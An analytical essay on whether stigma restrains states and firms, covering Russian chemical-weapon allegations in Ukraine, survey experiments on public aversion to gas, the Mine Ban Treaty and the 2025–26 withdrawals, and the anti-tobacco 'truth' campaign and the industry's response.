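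Ukraine has counted far more chemical incidents than the OPCW has examined. *Statement by the delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session*, from the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, reported more than 12,500 between the start of the invasion and March 2026. By November Ukrainian officials had raised the figure to more than 14,000, according to UNN's *Україна передала країнам-учасницям Конвенції результати розслідування застосування рф хімічних боєприпасів* (2026). Ukraine is at war with the country it accuses, and outsiders have checked only a handful of the cases. Ukraine says that Russian drones often drop gas grenades to drive soldiers out of shelter and into the reach of other weapons, so counting only deaths from the gas itself would understate its effect. By mid-2025 Ukrainian officials had linked at least three deaths and more than 2,500 injuries to chemical exposure.

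Chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, is more toxic than tear gas, and the convention bans it as a weapon in all circumstances. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it and imposed sanctions. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies described Russia's use of chemical weapons as "widespread and standardized", according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia accused of escalating chemical weapons attacks against Ukraine*. Britain also imposed sanctions on Russian individuals and an organization. These accusations rest on intelligence, whereas the OPCW's laboratory findings concern CS. The Atlantic Council article concludes that Russia expanded its use of chemical weapons because it had faced no significant consequences.

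Russia has lost some standing. In November 2025 it failed for the third year in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, while Ukraine won one with 99 votes (Krychkovska, 2025, *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). A month earlier the OPCW's director-general had called the growing number of allegations worldwide "of great concern" (OPCW, 2025, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*). In November 2026 the OPCW circulated a 79-page report in which Ukrainian investigators blamed Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in 2024. The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, and 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia's envoy claimed that the report relied on a fabricated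 post from a defunct Telegram channel.

Russia accuses Ukraine in turn. Its envoy told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin in January and April 2026, according to Aleshin (2026) in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*. Moscow has asked the OPCW to send experts and, according to Fenin (2026) in *Следствие везли*, expects them in 2027. Ukraine calls the accusations disinformation.

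In the 1960s American troops in Vietnam used CS, a tear gas, to force enemy soldiers out of bunkers and tunnels, much as Ukraine says Russian troops do now. The US government publicly defended the practice as humane and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas. Russia denies using it and invites inspectors to investigate Ukraine, so governments can clearly defend less in public than they could during the Vietnam War. Russia is also a full member of the convention, bound by law as well as stigma, and it seems to have broken the rule once trench warfare made gas useful again. It has mostly used tear gas, a borderline chemical weapon, and apparently not the nerve agents that would provoke the strongest reaction. Stigma may explain some of that caution, but so may fear of a harsher Western response and the fact that tear gas is cheap and effective enough.

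### What the public would accept

Leaders decide whether to use gas, but the stigma depends partly on what the public would tolerate. Researchers have studied that tolerance by describing an imaginary attack to survey respondents and randomly varying the weapon used. This separates feelings about the weapon from feelings about the war.

The best-known experiment concerns nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a laboratory where terrorists were building a nuclear bomb. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did. *Atomic Aversion* concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by how well they would work, rather than treating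 them as taboo.

In *The lesser evil?* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023), 2,350 Americans and Britons read a scenario in which their countries were fighting North Korea and taking heavy losses, and the commander proposed a bombing campaign, a nuclear strike or a chemical strike. Forty-three percent approved of the bombing, 21 percent of the nuclear strike and 14 percent of the chemical strike. Respondents correctly expected nuclear weapons to kill more civilians than chemical weapons, so they were not simply rejecting the deadlier weapon. Varying the stated death toll made no significant difference.

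A follow-up survey of 596 people suggested why. Most saw chemical and nuclear weapons as equally immoral, but more than twice as many associated "rogue states" with chemical weapons as with nuclear weapons. Sixty percent associated modern, powerful countries more strongly with nuclear weapons, while 6 percent associated them more strongly with chemical weapons. This resembles the diplomats' old idea that civilized states do not use gas, and it suggests that much of the stigma concerns the kind of country that would use such a weapon.

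Allison and colleagues found the opposite order. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 Americans pairs of hypothetical strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory, randomly varying the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths. With deaths and effectiveness held constant, respondents disliked nuclear weapons most, then biological, then chemical. Even when a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than a non-nuclear one, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike, which suggests a much stronger aversion than Press and colleagues had found.

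The studies' designs may explain much of their disagreement. Allison and colleagues offered respondents several alternatives to nuclear weapons, which makes refusing them easier, and described each weapon beforehand. They also found a small gap between chemical and nuclear weapons and a large one between either of these and conventional weapons. Both studies are evidence of an aversion to gas that does not depend on the number of deaths, but neither settles whether it is stronger than the aversion to nuclear weapons.

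Direct survey questions also overstate public aversion to chemical weapons. In a list experiment, researchers ask people how many items on a list they support, without asking which ones. A random half of the respondents get a list with one extra, sensitive item, and the difference between the groups' average counts is used to estimate the share of people who support it. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2021) reports three such experiments, which found that between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misstate their views on chemical weapons when asked directly. The researchers attribute this to fear of social disapproval. These people have learned not to defend gas in public without coming to believe that it is wrong.

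## Landmines: members, non-members and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state left the Mine Ban Treaty for more than 25 years after it took effect in 1999. Five states, all neighbors of Russia, then left between December 2025 and February 2026. For most of the treaty's existence, its members had little use for antipersonnel mines, but Russia's war in Ukraine made the weapon valuable again.

### What members gave up

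A state that joins the Mine Ban Treaty promises never to use, make or transfer antipersonnel mines, to destroy its stockpile within four years and to clear its mined land within ten. *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor report, counts 94 members that have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines and still hold mines. Destroying a stockpile costs money, and a government that does it can no longer lay mines at short notice. Finland and Poland, which joined only in 2012, each destroyed about a million mines.

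Clearing land has gone more slowly. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which draws on the 2026 edition of the annual report, 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. In 2014 members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five had done so by then. Members released about 1,115 square kilometers for normal use in 2024, and 80 percent of that was land where surveyors concluded, without searching the ground, that there were no mines. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometers and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearing charity.

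The number of people killed or injured fell from about 25 a day in 1999, according to early editions of the annual report, to about 9 a day in the 2014 edition. The rate has since doubled. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition counted 6,929 casualties in 2025, or 19 a day, the most since 2020. About 84 percent were civilians. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. In Syria, many were refugees and other civilians returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

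These figures are a poor measure of stigma. They include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, and a mine can kill someone decades after it was laid. The end of several wars explains part of the early fall in casualties. The ban also contributed somewhat, because it requires members to clear their land and has helped to raise money for clearance. This funding reached $1.07 billion in 2024. Improvised mines, which are mostly the work of armed groups outside the treaty, caused the largest group of casualties that year, 2,077.

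At least one member, Ukraine, has probably broken the rule in its own fighting, as discussed below, and Cambodia has been accused of breaking it. In July 2025 Thai soldiers patrolling the disputed border with Cambodia began losing legs to mines, and Thailand accused Cambodia of having just laid them. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and on its own side of the border. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Thailand took the matter to the UN Secretary-General under the treaty's procedure for such disputes. The 2026 edition found evidence of new use in the area but did not identify who was responsible. Cambodia has thousands of mine survivors and has hosted the treaty's conferences, so it had particular reason to deny the charge, whether or not it was true.

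### Whether signing changed conduct

Few member governments have used mines since they joined, but much of that may be a selection effect. In *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors* (2018), Kristian Gleditsch and colleagues studied mine use by governments and rebels in civil wars and found no effect of signing on governments after correcting for their earlier conduct. These governments seem to have signed and complied because they were already not using mines.

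That result concerns the use of mines. A government that had laid no mines for decades and then destroyed a million stockpiled mines changed its conduct, but a study of use would show no change. The treaty may have had more effect on members' stockpiles than on how they fought.

Armed groups cannot join treaties, so Geneva Call, a Swiss organization, asks them to sign a "deed of commitment" renouncing antipersonnel mines and to accept monitoring. Gleditsch and colleagues found that these pledges, unlike governments' treaty signatures, seem to have reduced the use of mines. This is plausible because mines are cheap and suit the weaker side in a war, so rebels had more to give up than most signatory governments did. They also had more standing to gain, since a group that behaves like a responsible government can hope that foreign governments will treat it as one.

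Selection may still account for part of this, because a group that wants foreign approval is more likely both to sign a pledge and to stop using mines. At least 70 armed groups have renounced mines since 1997, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), but none made a new pledge between January 2024 and October 2025. A pledge also lasts only as long as the group that makes it. In Colombia, the FARC guerrillas gave up mines as part of their peace agreement with the government, but factions that rejected the peace were responsible for 708 of the 1,007 incidents of mine use that the government recorded in 2024.

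### Bower's argument about states outside the treaty

The conduct of non-parties is a better test of stigma. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a large majority of states can set a new standard of acceptable conduct by treaty even when the great powers oppose it. In his view, states outside the treaty come to avoid mines, or to justify keeping them in terms the members would recognize, because they deal with governments that regard the weapon as disreputable.

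The UN General Assembly votes each year on a resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty, and the number of states in favour rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024. Non-members such as India, Pakistan and South Korea abstain, saying they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but have special security needs. Russia abstained for many years, but in 2024 it cast the only vote against.

American conduct is stronger evidence. The United States scattered antipersonnel mines in the Gulf War of 1991 and has since used them, as far as anyone knows, only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting them in 1992 and has made no new ones since the 1990s. No treaty required any of these changes. The United States was also the largest funder of mine clearance, as Abramson (2026) points out in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

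The timing fits Bower's argument poorly, though. Congress halted landmine exports in October 1992, the month campaigners founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and five years before the treaty opened for signature. American campaigners and their Senate allies may deserve the credit for this. If so, the stigma was affecting American policy before other states had set any standard by treaty.

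A more serious objection is that American commanders didn't much want the mines. American forces scattered about 118,000 mines of all kinds in the Gulf War, but a 2002 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found no evidence in military records that they had killed or injured any enemy soldiers. Some commanders had been reluctant to use them because they might slow or endanger their own troops. The later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were mostly against insurgents, and American soldiers there wanted to move freely. They could also use Claymore mines, which the treaty allows if a soldier sets them off by hand. In Korea, where planners feared a mass infantry attack, every president kept the option of using mines.

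American forces also usually fought beside allies who had joined the treaty. British or Canadian troops could not lawfully help to lay antipersonnel mines, so a US commander who used them would have caused legal trouble for the coalition. The treaty therefore affected the United States even though it was not a member, but through inconvenience as much as through shame.

If Americans had come to regard the weapon as shameful, one would expect official policy to settle down. Presidents instead rewrote it seven times.

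| Year | President | Change in policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | Gives up mines that do not destroy themselves, except in Korea |
| 1998 | Clinton | Aims to join the treaty by 2006 if alternatives are ready |
| 2004 | G. W. Bush | Drops the aim of joining and allows self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2014 | Obama | Ends production, then limits use to Korea, and aims to join eventually |
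| 2020 | Trump | Lifts the limit to Korea and allows production |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limit to Korea and bars exports |
| 2025 | Trump | Lifts the limit to Korea again |

Democratic presidents tightened the rules and Republican presidents loosened them, so the two parties evidently never came to share the norm. Conduct was much steadier than policy. American forces were allowed to use self-destructing mines in any war from 2004 to 2014 and again from 2020 to 2022, but there is no record that they did. Bower's norm could reasonably explain this restraint, but so could the low value that commanders placed on the weapon, and this record isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

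Non-members with a pressing military need used mines anyway. India and Pakistan both laid mines on an enormous scale along their border when they came close to war in 2001–02, four years after the Ottawa signing. Myanmar's army has increased its use of mines in recent years and has forced villagers to walk ahead of its soldiers through mined areas. Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine. Bower's argument best fits states like the United States before 2024, which had only a limited need for mines.

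### Mines for Ukraine

In November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and two weeks later it announced a second transfer. Its 2022 policy had promised not to help anyone outside Korea do what the treaty forbids. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russian troops were now leading their attacks on foot and that the Ukrainians "have a need for things that can help slow down that effort" (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). The administration described the transfers as a limited exception and stressed that the mines would become inert after a set time.

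A president who had brought American policy close to the treaty set that policy aside within two and a half years, when a partner badly needed mines. This reversal counts against Bower's argument more than the policy changes between parties do. It is also evidence that the norm had some influence on the administration, which presented the decision as a departure from a rule it still accepted.

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2006. Social media posts by its soldiers indicate that they have used antipersonnel mines, though International Campaign to Ban Landmines researchers call the scale unclear. Ukraine has also been investigating reports that its forces fired rockets carrying mines into the area around Izium in 2022, when Russia occupied the city. In July 2025 the government notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war. It argued that the invasion was a fundamental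 change of circumstances, which can release a state from some treaties. Ukraine said it had joined while relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Its foreign ministry added that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage".

Campaigners replied that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and has no provision for suspension. A member can withdraw, but the withdrawal cannot take effect while that member is at war. The drafters clearly meant to stop governments from leaving just when the ban became a disadvantage. In December 2025 the other members formally rejected the suspension and called on Ukraine, which had stayed away from their meeting, to keep working within the treaty.

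Ukraine's moral complaint is harder to answer than its legal one. Russia had never joined the mine ban, so it restrained only the country under attack. Most members of the Geneva Protocol had kept the right to answer gas with gas, but members of the mine ban could not lawfully use mines even against an enemy that used them.

### Five withdrawals

In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons they might use. Finland's prime minister followed two weeks later, saying Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more versatile ways to prepare for changes in its security. The parliaments approved the withdrawals, and each government gave the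 six months' notice the treaty requires. The three Baltic states left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20.

All five withdrawing states had supported the treaty, voting for the annual UN resolution and condemning Russia's use of mines. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in urging every state to join the treaty without delay, and less than six months later it announced that it would leave.

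Several of their armies had recently said they did not need the weapon. In January 2024 the Latvian armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said mines were ineffective against mechanized infantry and heavily armed units, and that watching minefields around the clock in peacetime would take many people. The commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that experts saw no current need to withdraw. In 2022 the Finnish military said it did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical capability.

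New developments may have changed the governments' views. Russian assaults by small groups on foot, the kind of attack antipersonnel mines stop best, had become common. The change of president in Washington had also made American protection look less certain. Or the governments may have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would defend every kilometer. That signal works even if nobody lays a mine, but Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will begin producing mines, so those three intend more than a signal.

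### The American memo

On December 2, 2025, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memo revoking the rules that implemented Biden's policy. *The Washington Post* revealed the memo about two weeks later. In it, the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, describes mines as a "force multiplier" that lets a smaller force delay a larger one and steer it into concentrated fire. The memo ordered a review of the policy within 90 days and set interim rules that apply until the secretary signs a new policy.

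The interim rules contain no geographic limits. Regional commanders, rather than the president or the secretary, may approve the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". A department official explained that "war is exceptional" when the same phrase appeared in the 2020 policy.

The memo keeps one older restriction, which bars American forces from using mines that stay active indefinitely. Every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it. The treaty bans self-destructing mines too, but the US government defends them on humanitarian grounds, as earlier administrations did, and says its limits go beyond what international law requires.

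An early test came in March 2026, during the American war with Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* report in which munitions experts identified American antitank mines scattered across a residential area near Shiraz, apparently the first American use of mines in more than two decades. The air-dropped Gator system that carries them usually mixes in antipersonnel mines, but TRT World reported that the published images showed none. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth in a letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), whether antipersonnel mines had been included. If the crews left them out, the United States was still holding back from using that weapon after the rule that required it to had ended, but a few photographs can't establish that they were left out.

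### A dead norm or a weaker one

Price judged the gas taboo in Syria by how the violator justified itself and how others responded. Judged by how states justify themselves, the norm against mines still has some force. The five withdrawing governments announced their plans, gave public reasons and remained bound by the treaty through the six months' notice. Ukraine, while fighting for survival, sent the UN a legal argument instead of ignoring the treaty.

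But giving notice shows respect for treaties in general, and a government leaving a fisheries agreement would also give notice. Evidence of a stigma on mines in particular has to come from what the governments said about mines, and by 2025 the burden of proof had moved back toward supporters of the ban. Defense ministries in the 1990s had to show that mines were worth the harm, but in 2025 ministers asked only for flexibility, some of them against the recent advice of their own generals.

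Other states responded mildly. The UN Secretary-General, the African Group and at least 22 members expressed concern, and the members' meeting in December recorded its "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. No government imposed a penalty, and the five remain in good standing in NATO and the European Union. No other member had withdrawn by November 2026, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined. The treaty now has 162 members.

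Gas still carries a heavier stigma than landmines. No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments accused of using gas deny it. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said openly that they will make antipersonnel mines, so the weapons are no longer taboo there. Their governments seem to hold that mines are wrong except for a country facing a much larger army across a land border. That is close to the exception the United States wanted for Korea.

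## Tobacco marketing: turning public opinion against an industry

Opponents of gas and landmines wanted governments to give up a weapon, but opponents of smoking faced companies that sold a legal and very profitable product to tens of millions of Americans, and no legislature was likely to ban it. From 1990, some of them tried to make the companies themselves disreputable. The results are easier to study than those of the weapons campaigns because researchers can count smokers and anti-industry advertisements, and compare places that saw many of them with places that saw few.

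### The smoker and the company

Public-health officials call this strategy denormalization: making smoking, or the tobacco industry, seem abnormal and discreditable. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, a study of Norwegian attitudes, lists indoor smoking bans, advertising bans and rules that make shops hide their cigarettes as methods of denormalization. A law can therefore cause the stigma as well as result from it, which makes law and stigma hard to separate.

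Campaigns that shame smokers emphasize that other people dislike the habit and that it harms bystanders, while campaigns that shame tobacco companies emphasize that the companies lie to people to sell them something that will kill them. The second approach treats smokers as victims rather than offenders, which seems fairer to people who are addicted and mostly started in their teens. It may also work better on teenagers, who sometimes smoke because adults tell them not to, since they can rebel against tobacco executives by refusing to smoke.

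### California, Florida and "truth"

In 1988 Californians voted to raise the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and to spend part of the money on a campaign against smoking. The advertisements began in 1990. In one of the first, an actor playing a tobacco executive tells colleagues in a smoke-filled room that they need thousands of new smokers a day to replace those who quit or die. Others dealt with secondhand smoke and quitting. The National Academies report that adult smoking in the state fell from 22.7 percent in 1989 to 18 percent in 1993, about twice the national rate of decline. But the tax increase took effect in January 1989, so Californians were also paying more for cigarettes while the advertisements ran.

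In the 1990s campaigners obtained much stronger evidence against the industry. In 1994 an anonymous source sent thousands of pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. Lawsuits by the states then forced the industry to release millions more. The papers showed that companies had known for decades that smoking caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive, had denied both in public, and had studied teenagers as future customers. Companies could not answer the charge of lying by changing the product, for example by adding a filter.

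Florida settled its own lawsuit against the industry in 1997 and launched a youth campaign called "truth" the next year. Its television advertisements showed teenagers confronting the industry. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media*, report that the program had a budget of $78 million and that 96 percent of young Floridians knew of the campaign within a year. Between September 1998 and May 2001, the share of 12-to-17-year-olds who smoked fell by 31 percent.

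The campaign became national through the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998. The largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, accept limits on their marketing and fund a new anti-smoking foundation, the American Legacy Foundation. The foundation launched the national "truth" campaign in February 2000 and promoted it as a youth brand, with its own T-shirts and stickers. In its best-known advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from smoking. The companies had anticipated such attacks, and the settlement barred the foundation from "vilification" of any person or company. The cigarette maker Lorillard accused the foundation of breaking this clause, but Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006.

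### Did "truth" reduce smoking?

The main evaluation, published by Matthew Farrelly and colleagues in 2005, used differences in how often the "truth" advertisements ran across the country's 210 television markets. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programs, the team compared the amount of advertising in each student's market with answers to a national survey, which asked about 50,000 students aged roughly 13 to 18 every spring whether they had smoked in the past 30 days. The team adjusted for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control and family background. Students in markets with more of the advertising were less likely to smoke.

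Between 1999 and 2002 the share of students who smoked fell by 7.3 percentage points, to 18 percent. Farrelly's team estimated that without the "truth" campaign it would have fallen by 5.7 points, to 19.6 percent. On that estimate the campaign accounts for 22 percent of the decline, or about 300,000 fewer young smokers by 2002.

In the team's next study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009) used yearly interviews from 1997 to 2004 with the same 8,904 people, who were 12 to 17 at the start. An increase in advertising equal to about 100 more "truth" advertisements per average viewer was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of starting to smoke. They estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 adolescents from trying cigarettes by 2004.

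Both studies could mistake a difference between places for an effect of the advertising. Cities got more of the advertisements than rural areas did, and city people already smoked less, so the results depend on how well the researchers adjusted for this. The foundation also had a stake in the findings. Its president, Cheryl Healton, was one of the authors in 2005. Its later claim to have kept more than 300,000 young people from smoking in a single year, reported in Truth Initiative's *truth® campaign prevents more than 300,000 young people from smoking*, comes from a study led by its own chief research officer. (The foundation has since changed its name to Truth Initiative.)

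Researchers also ran a randomized experiment, which avoids the problem of comparing places that differ. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of about 35,000 students in seven communities, some of which were randomly assigned to receive extra "truth" advertising. Smoking did not differ significantly between the communities with extra advertising and the rest. But students in the communities with extra advertising were only slightly more likely to say they had seen the advertisements, and seven communities are too few to detect a modest effect. The experiment therefore doesn't support the campaign, but it is only weak evidence against it.

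Davis and colleagues compared individual students by how often they remembered seeing the advertisements. Nonsmokers who remembered seeing them most often had 25 percent lower odds of taking up smoking than those who remembered seeing them least often. Among students at low risk of smoking, those who remembered seeing them most often were also about twice as likely to believe that cigarette companies try to get young people to start. However, students who already disliked smoking may have paid more attention to the advertisements. Only 47 percent of the original students completed all three surveys.

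The same data also cover the industry's own campaign. From 1998 to 2002 Philip Morris ran youth advertisements called "Think. Don't Smoke", in which well-behaved teenagers explained why they did not smoke. Nonsmokers who remembered these best had 76 percent higher odds of forming an intention to smoke soon. This result has the same weaknesses as the others, but it fits the idea that a campaign against the companies works on teenagers who would ignore a polite warning about cigarettes.

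Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found that anti-smoking advertising had no lasting effect. They studied about 7,500 Americans who were in their last year of high school between 2001 and 2015 and had never smoked. The amount of advertising in their area at 18 made no measurable difference to whether they had started smoking one or two years later. Eighteen is late to begin measuring a campaign aimed at younger teenagers, and television was losing young viewers by then. Even so, a stigma that had taken hold should probably have lasted through a year or two of adulthood.

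Florida's experience also suggests that the effect fades. The legislature cut the program's budget in stages to $1 million by 2003. Dietz and colleagues found that youth smoking kept falling until 2004, when most young people could still recall the advertisements. By 2006, smoking among those aged 16 and over had risen by 21 percent. The rise was barely statistically significant under a lenient test, and the study had no comparison state. But each year's new teenagers have not seen the old advertisements, so a campaign aimed at them has to keep running.

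This evidence suggests that "truth" modestly reduced youth smoking for a few years. It is less clear how much of that was due to stigma, because the advertisements also gave facts about addiction, disease and the ingredients of cigarettes. The death toll could have frightened teenagers away from smoking without making them think any worse of Philip Morris.

### Hostility to the industry

Ling, Neilands and Glantz (2007), in *The effect of support for action against the tobacco industry on smoking*, analyzed a 2002 survey of 9,455 Californians aged 18 to 29 and found that hostility to the tobacco industry had two separate parts, mistrust of the companies and support for action against them. UCSF (2009) described a later national survey of people aged 18 to 25, in which those who supported action against the industry were one-third as likely to smoke as those who did not.

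That is a large difference, but it may be weak evidence about the effect of shaming the companies. The national survey measured support by asking whether people agreed with three statements. Two were about opposing smoking in general, and only the third, "I would like to see cigarette companies go out of business", mentioned the industry. Nonsmokers agree with such statements more easily, since they lose nothing if cigarettes disappear. Whether people smoke may therefore affect their attitude as much as the reverse.

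Mistrust also did not prevent young people from using nicotine. In Truth Initiative's *Seeing through Big Tobacco's Spin*, a survey from around 2020, young people overwhelmingly distrusted the industry and wanted the government to regulate it more, as did most young tobacco users. Yet about one in five high school students was vaping. Many of them may not have thought of e-cigarettes as a tobacco company's product. Juul, the most popular brand, began as a separate start-up, although Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, bought 35 percent of it in 2018.

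### Prices, laws and shame

Cigarette sales were falling well before anyone campaigned against the industry on television. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023), US sales peaked at 636.5 billion cigarettes in 1981 and had dropped 18 percent by 1990, when California's advertisements began. Sales fell to 458.6 billion in 1998 and 173.5 billion in 2022.

The two steepest yearly falls in cigarette sales since 1963 both followed price increases. Sales fell by 10.3 percent in 1999, after the companies raised prices to pay for their 1998 settlement with the states, and by about 10 percent in 2009, when the federal tax rose by 62 cents a pack. The 1999 fall came before the "truth" anti-smoking campaign was on national television. Shame may have made it easier for smokers to quit when prices rose, but its effect is not visible in the sales figures alone.

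In the same years, the Master Settlement Agreement also restricted tobacco marketing, including cartoon characters, most outdoor advertising, branded merchandise, most sponsorships and paid appearances in films (Levy, Liber and colleagues, 2022, *Follow the money*). State taxes were rising, and many states were banning smoking indoors. An indoor ban is a law that makes smoking less convenient, but it can also work partly through stigma because smokers have to stand outside.

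Stigma may also have helped to get the laws passed, which is the lawmakers' route described earlier. The best evidence is a global treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the commercial interests of the tobacco industry. Governments routinely consult other industries about rules that will affect them, but this article treats tobacco companies as unfit for that role. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* reports that such measures have reduced the industry's ability to take part in public health debates.

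American politics fits the theory less well. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, long before the companies' internal papers came out. In June 1998, soon after courts released some of the most damaging documents, the Senate abandoned a major tobacco bill following an expensive industry advertising campaign. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes in 2009, Philip Morris supported the law and its main rivals opposed it. Florida's legislature cut the budget for the "truth" campaign while youth smoking was falling. Stigma probably made it more embarrassing for politicians to defend the companies in public, but they could still help the companies when few voters were watching.

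Some retailers have stopped selling tobacco voluntarily. CVS, a national pharmacy chain, did so in 2014, expecting to lose about $2 billion a year in sales. *Understanding Community Norms Surrounding Tobacco Sales* cites this as a possible early sign that selling cigarettes was becoming disreputable. It also reports that 56 percent of San Franciscans and 57 percent of New Yorkers in earlier surveys favored banning tobacco sales in pharmacies. CVS also had a business motive, since it wanted hospitals and insurers to treat it as a health care company. But that motive existed only because selling cigarettes made a health care company look bad, so this is one of the clearer cases of stigma changing a firm's conduct.

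### How the companies adapted

Philip Morris's internal papers show that the stigma affected its top managers. In the early 1990s they seriously discussed leaving the tobacco business, partly because public attitudes to smoking had changed. They decided to repair the company's image instead. In 1993 a consultant advised on a new identity to help the company escape the stigma of selling cigarettes.

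In January 2003 the parent company of Philip Morris, which also owned the food company Kraft, became Altria Group. The Grocer reported the company's explanation that the name came from the Latin *altus*, meaning "high", and would distinguish the parent more clearly from its operating companies. The cigarette businesses kept the name Philip Morris, so the change moved the stigma away from the parent and the food business and left it on the part that sold cigarettes. Altria went further by separating from Kraft in 2007 and from Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States, in 2008.

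A 2003 statement by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Philip Morris is Changing Its Name, But Not Its Harmful Practices*, said the new name would not stop a single child from starting to smoke. Campaigners also criticized the company's philanthropy. In 1999 Philip Morris gave about $75 million to charity and then began a $100 million advertising campaign about its good works. Rampton, in *Philip Morris Sheds Its Skin*, quotes Jeffrey Wigand, a former Brown & Williamson research executive, complaining that the company spent more on publicizing its good works than on doing them. The companies' spending on advertisements meant to discourage youth smoking also fell once public attention moved on, from $74.2 million in 2002 to $1.8 million in 2022, according to FTC figures.

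The companies also changed how they sold cigarettes. Levy and colleagues calculate that direct advertising fell from 78 percent of cigarette marketing in 1975 to 3 percent in 2019, while price discounts rose from 9 percent in 1998 to 90 percent. According to the FTC report for 2022, still the latest in mid-2026, total marketing spending was $8.01 billion, nearly 86 percent of which went to retailers and wholesalers to lower the price smokers pay.

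Advertising bans and tax rises explain most of the shift to price discounts. But discounts also suited companies with a bad name, because they work even on people who despise the seller, need no glamorous image and attract little public notice. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Significant Tobacco Tax Increases Reduce Tobacco Use, Despite Price Discounts and Promotions* (2026) puts discounts and coupons at 81 cents a pack in 2022. It also cites an estimate that discounts and promotions have kept smoking rates at least 3 percent higher than they would have been without them. In 2006, a federal court ruling under the racketeering laws found that the companies knew young people were especially sensitive to price and went on using discounts to sell to them.

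The companies also responded by selling nicotine in less stigmatized forms, including vapes, devices that heat tobacco without burning it, and nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip. The largest American makers of smokeless tobacco sold $1.06 billion worth of nicotine pouches, lozenges and similar products in 2022, more than twice as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. Philip Morris International bought the maker of Zyn, the leading American pouch, in 2022. By 2025, products it calls "smoke-free" brought in about two-fifths of its revenue.

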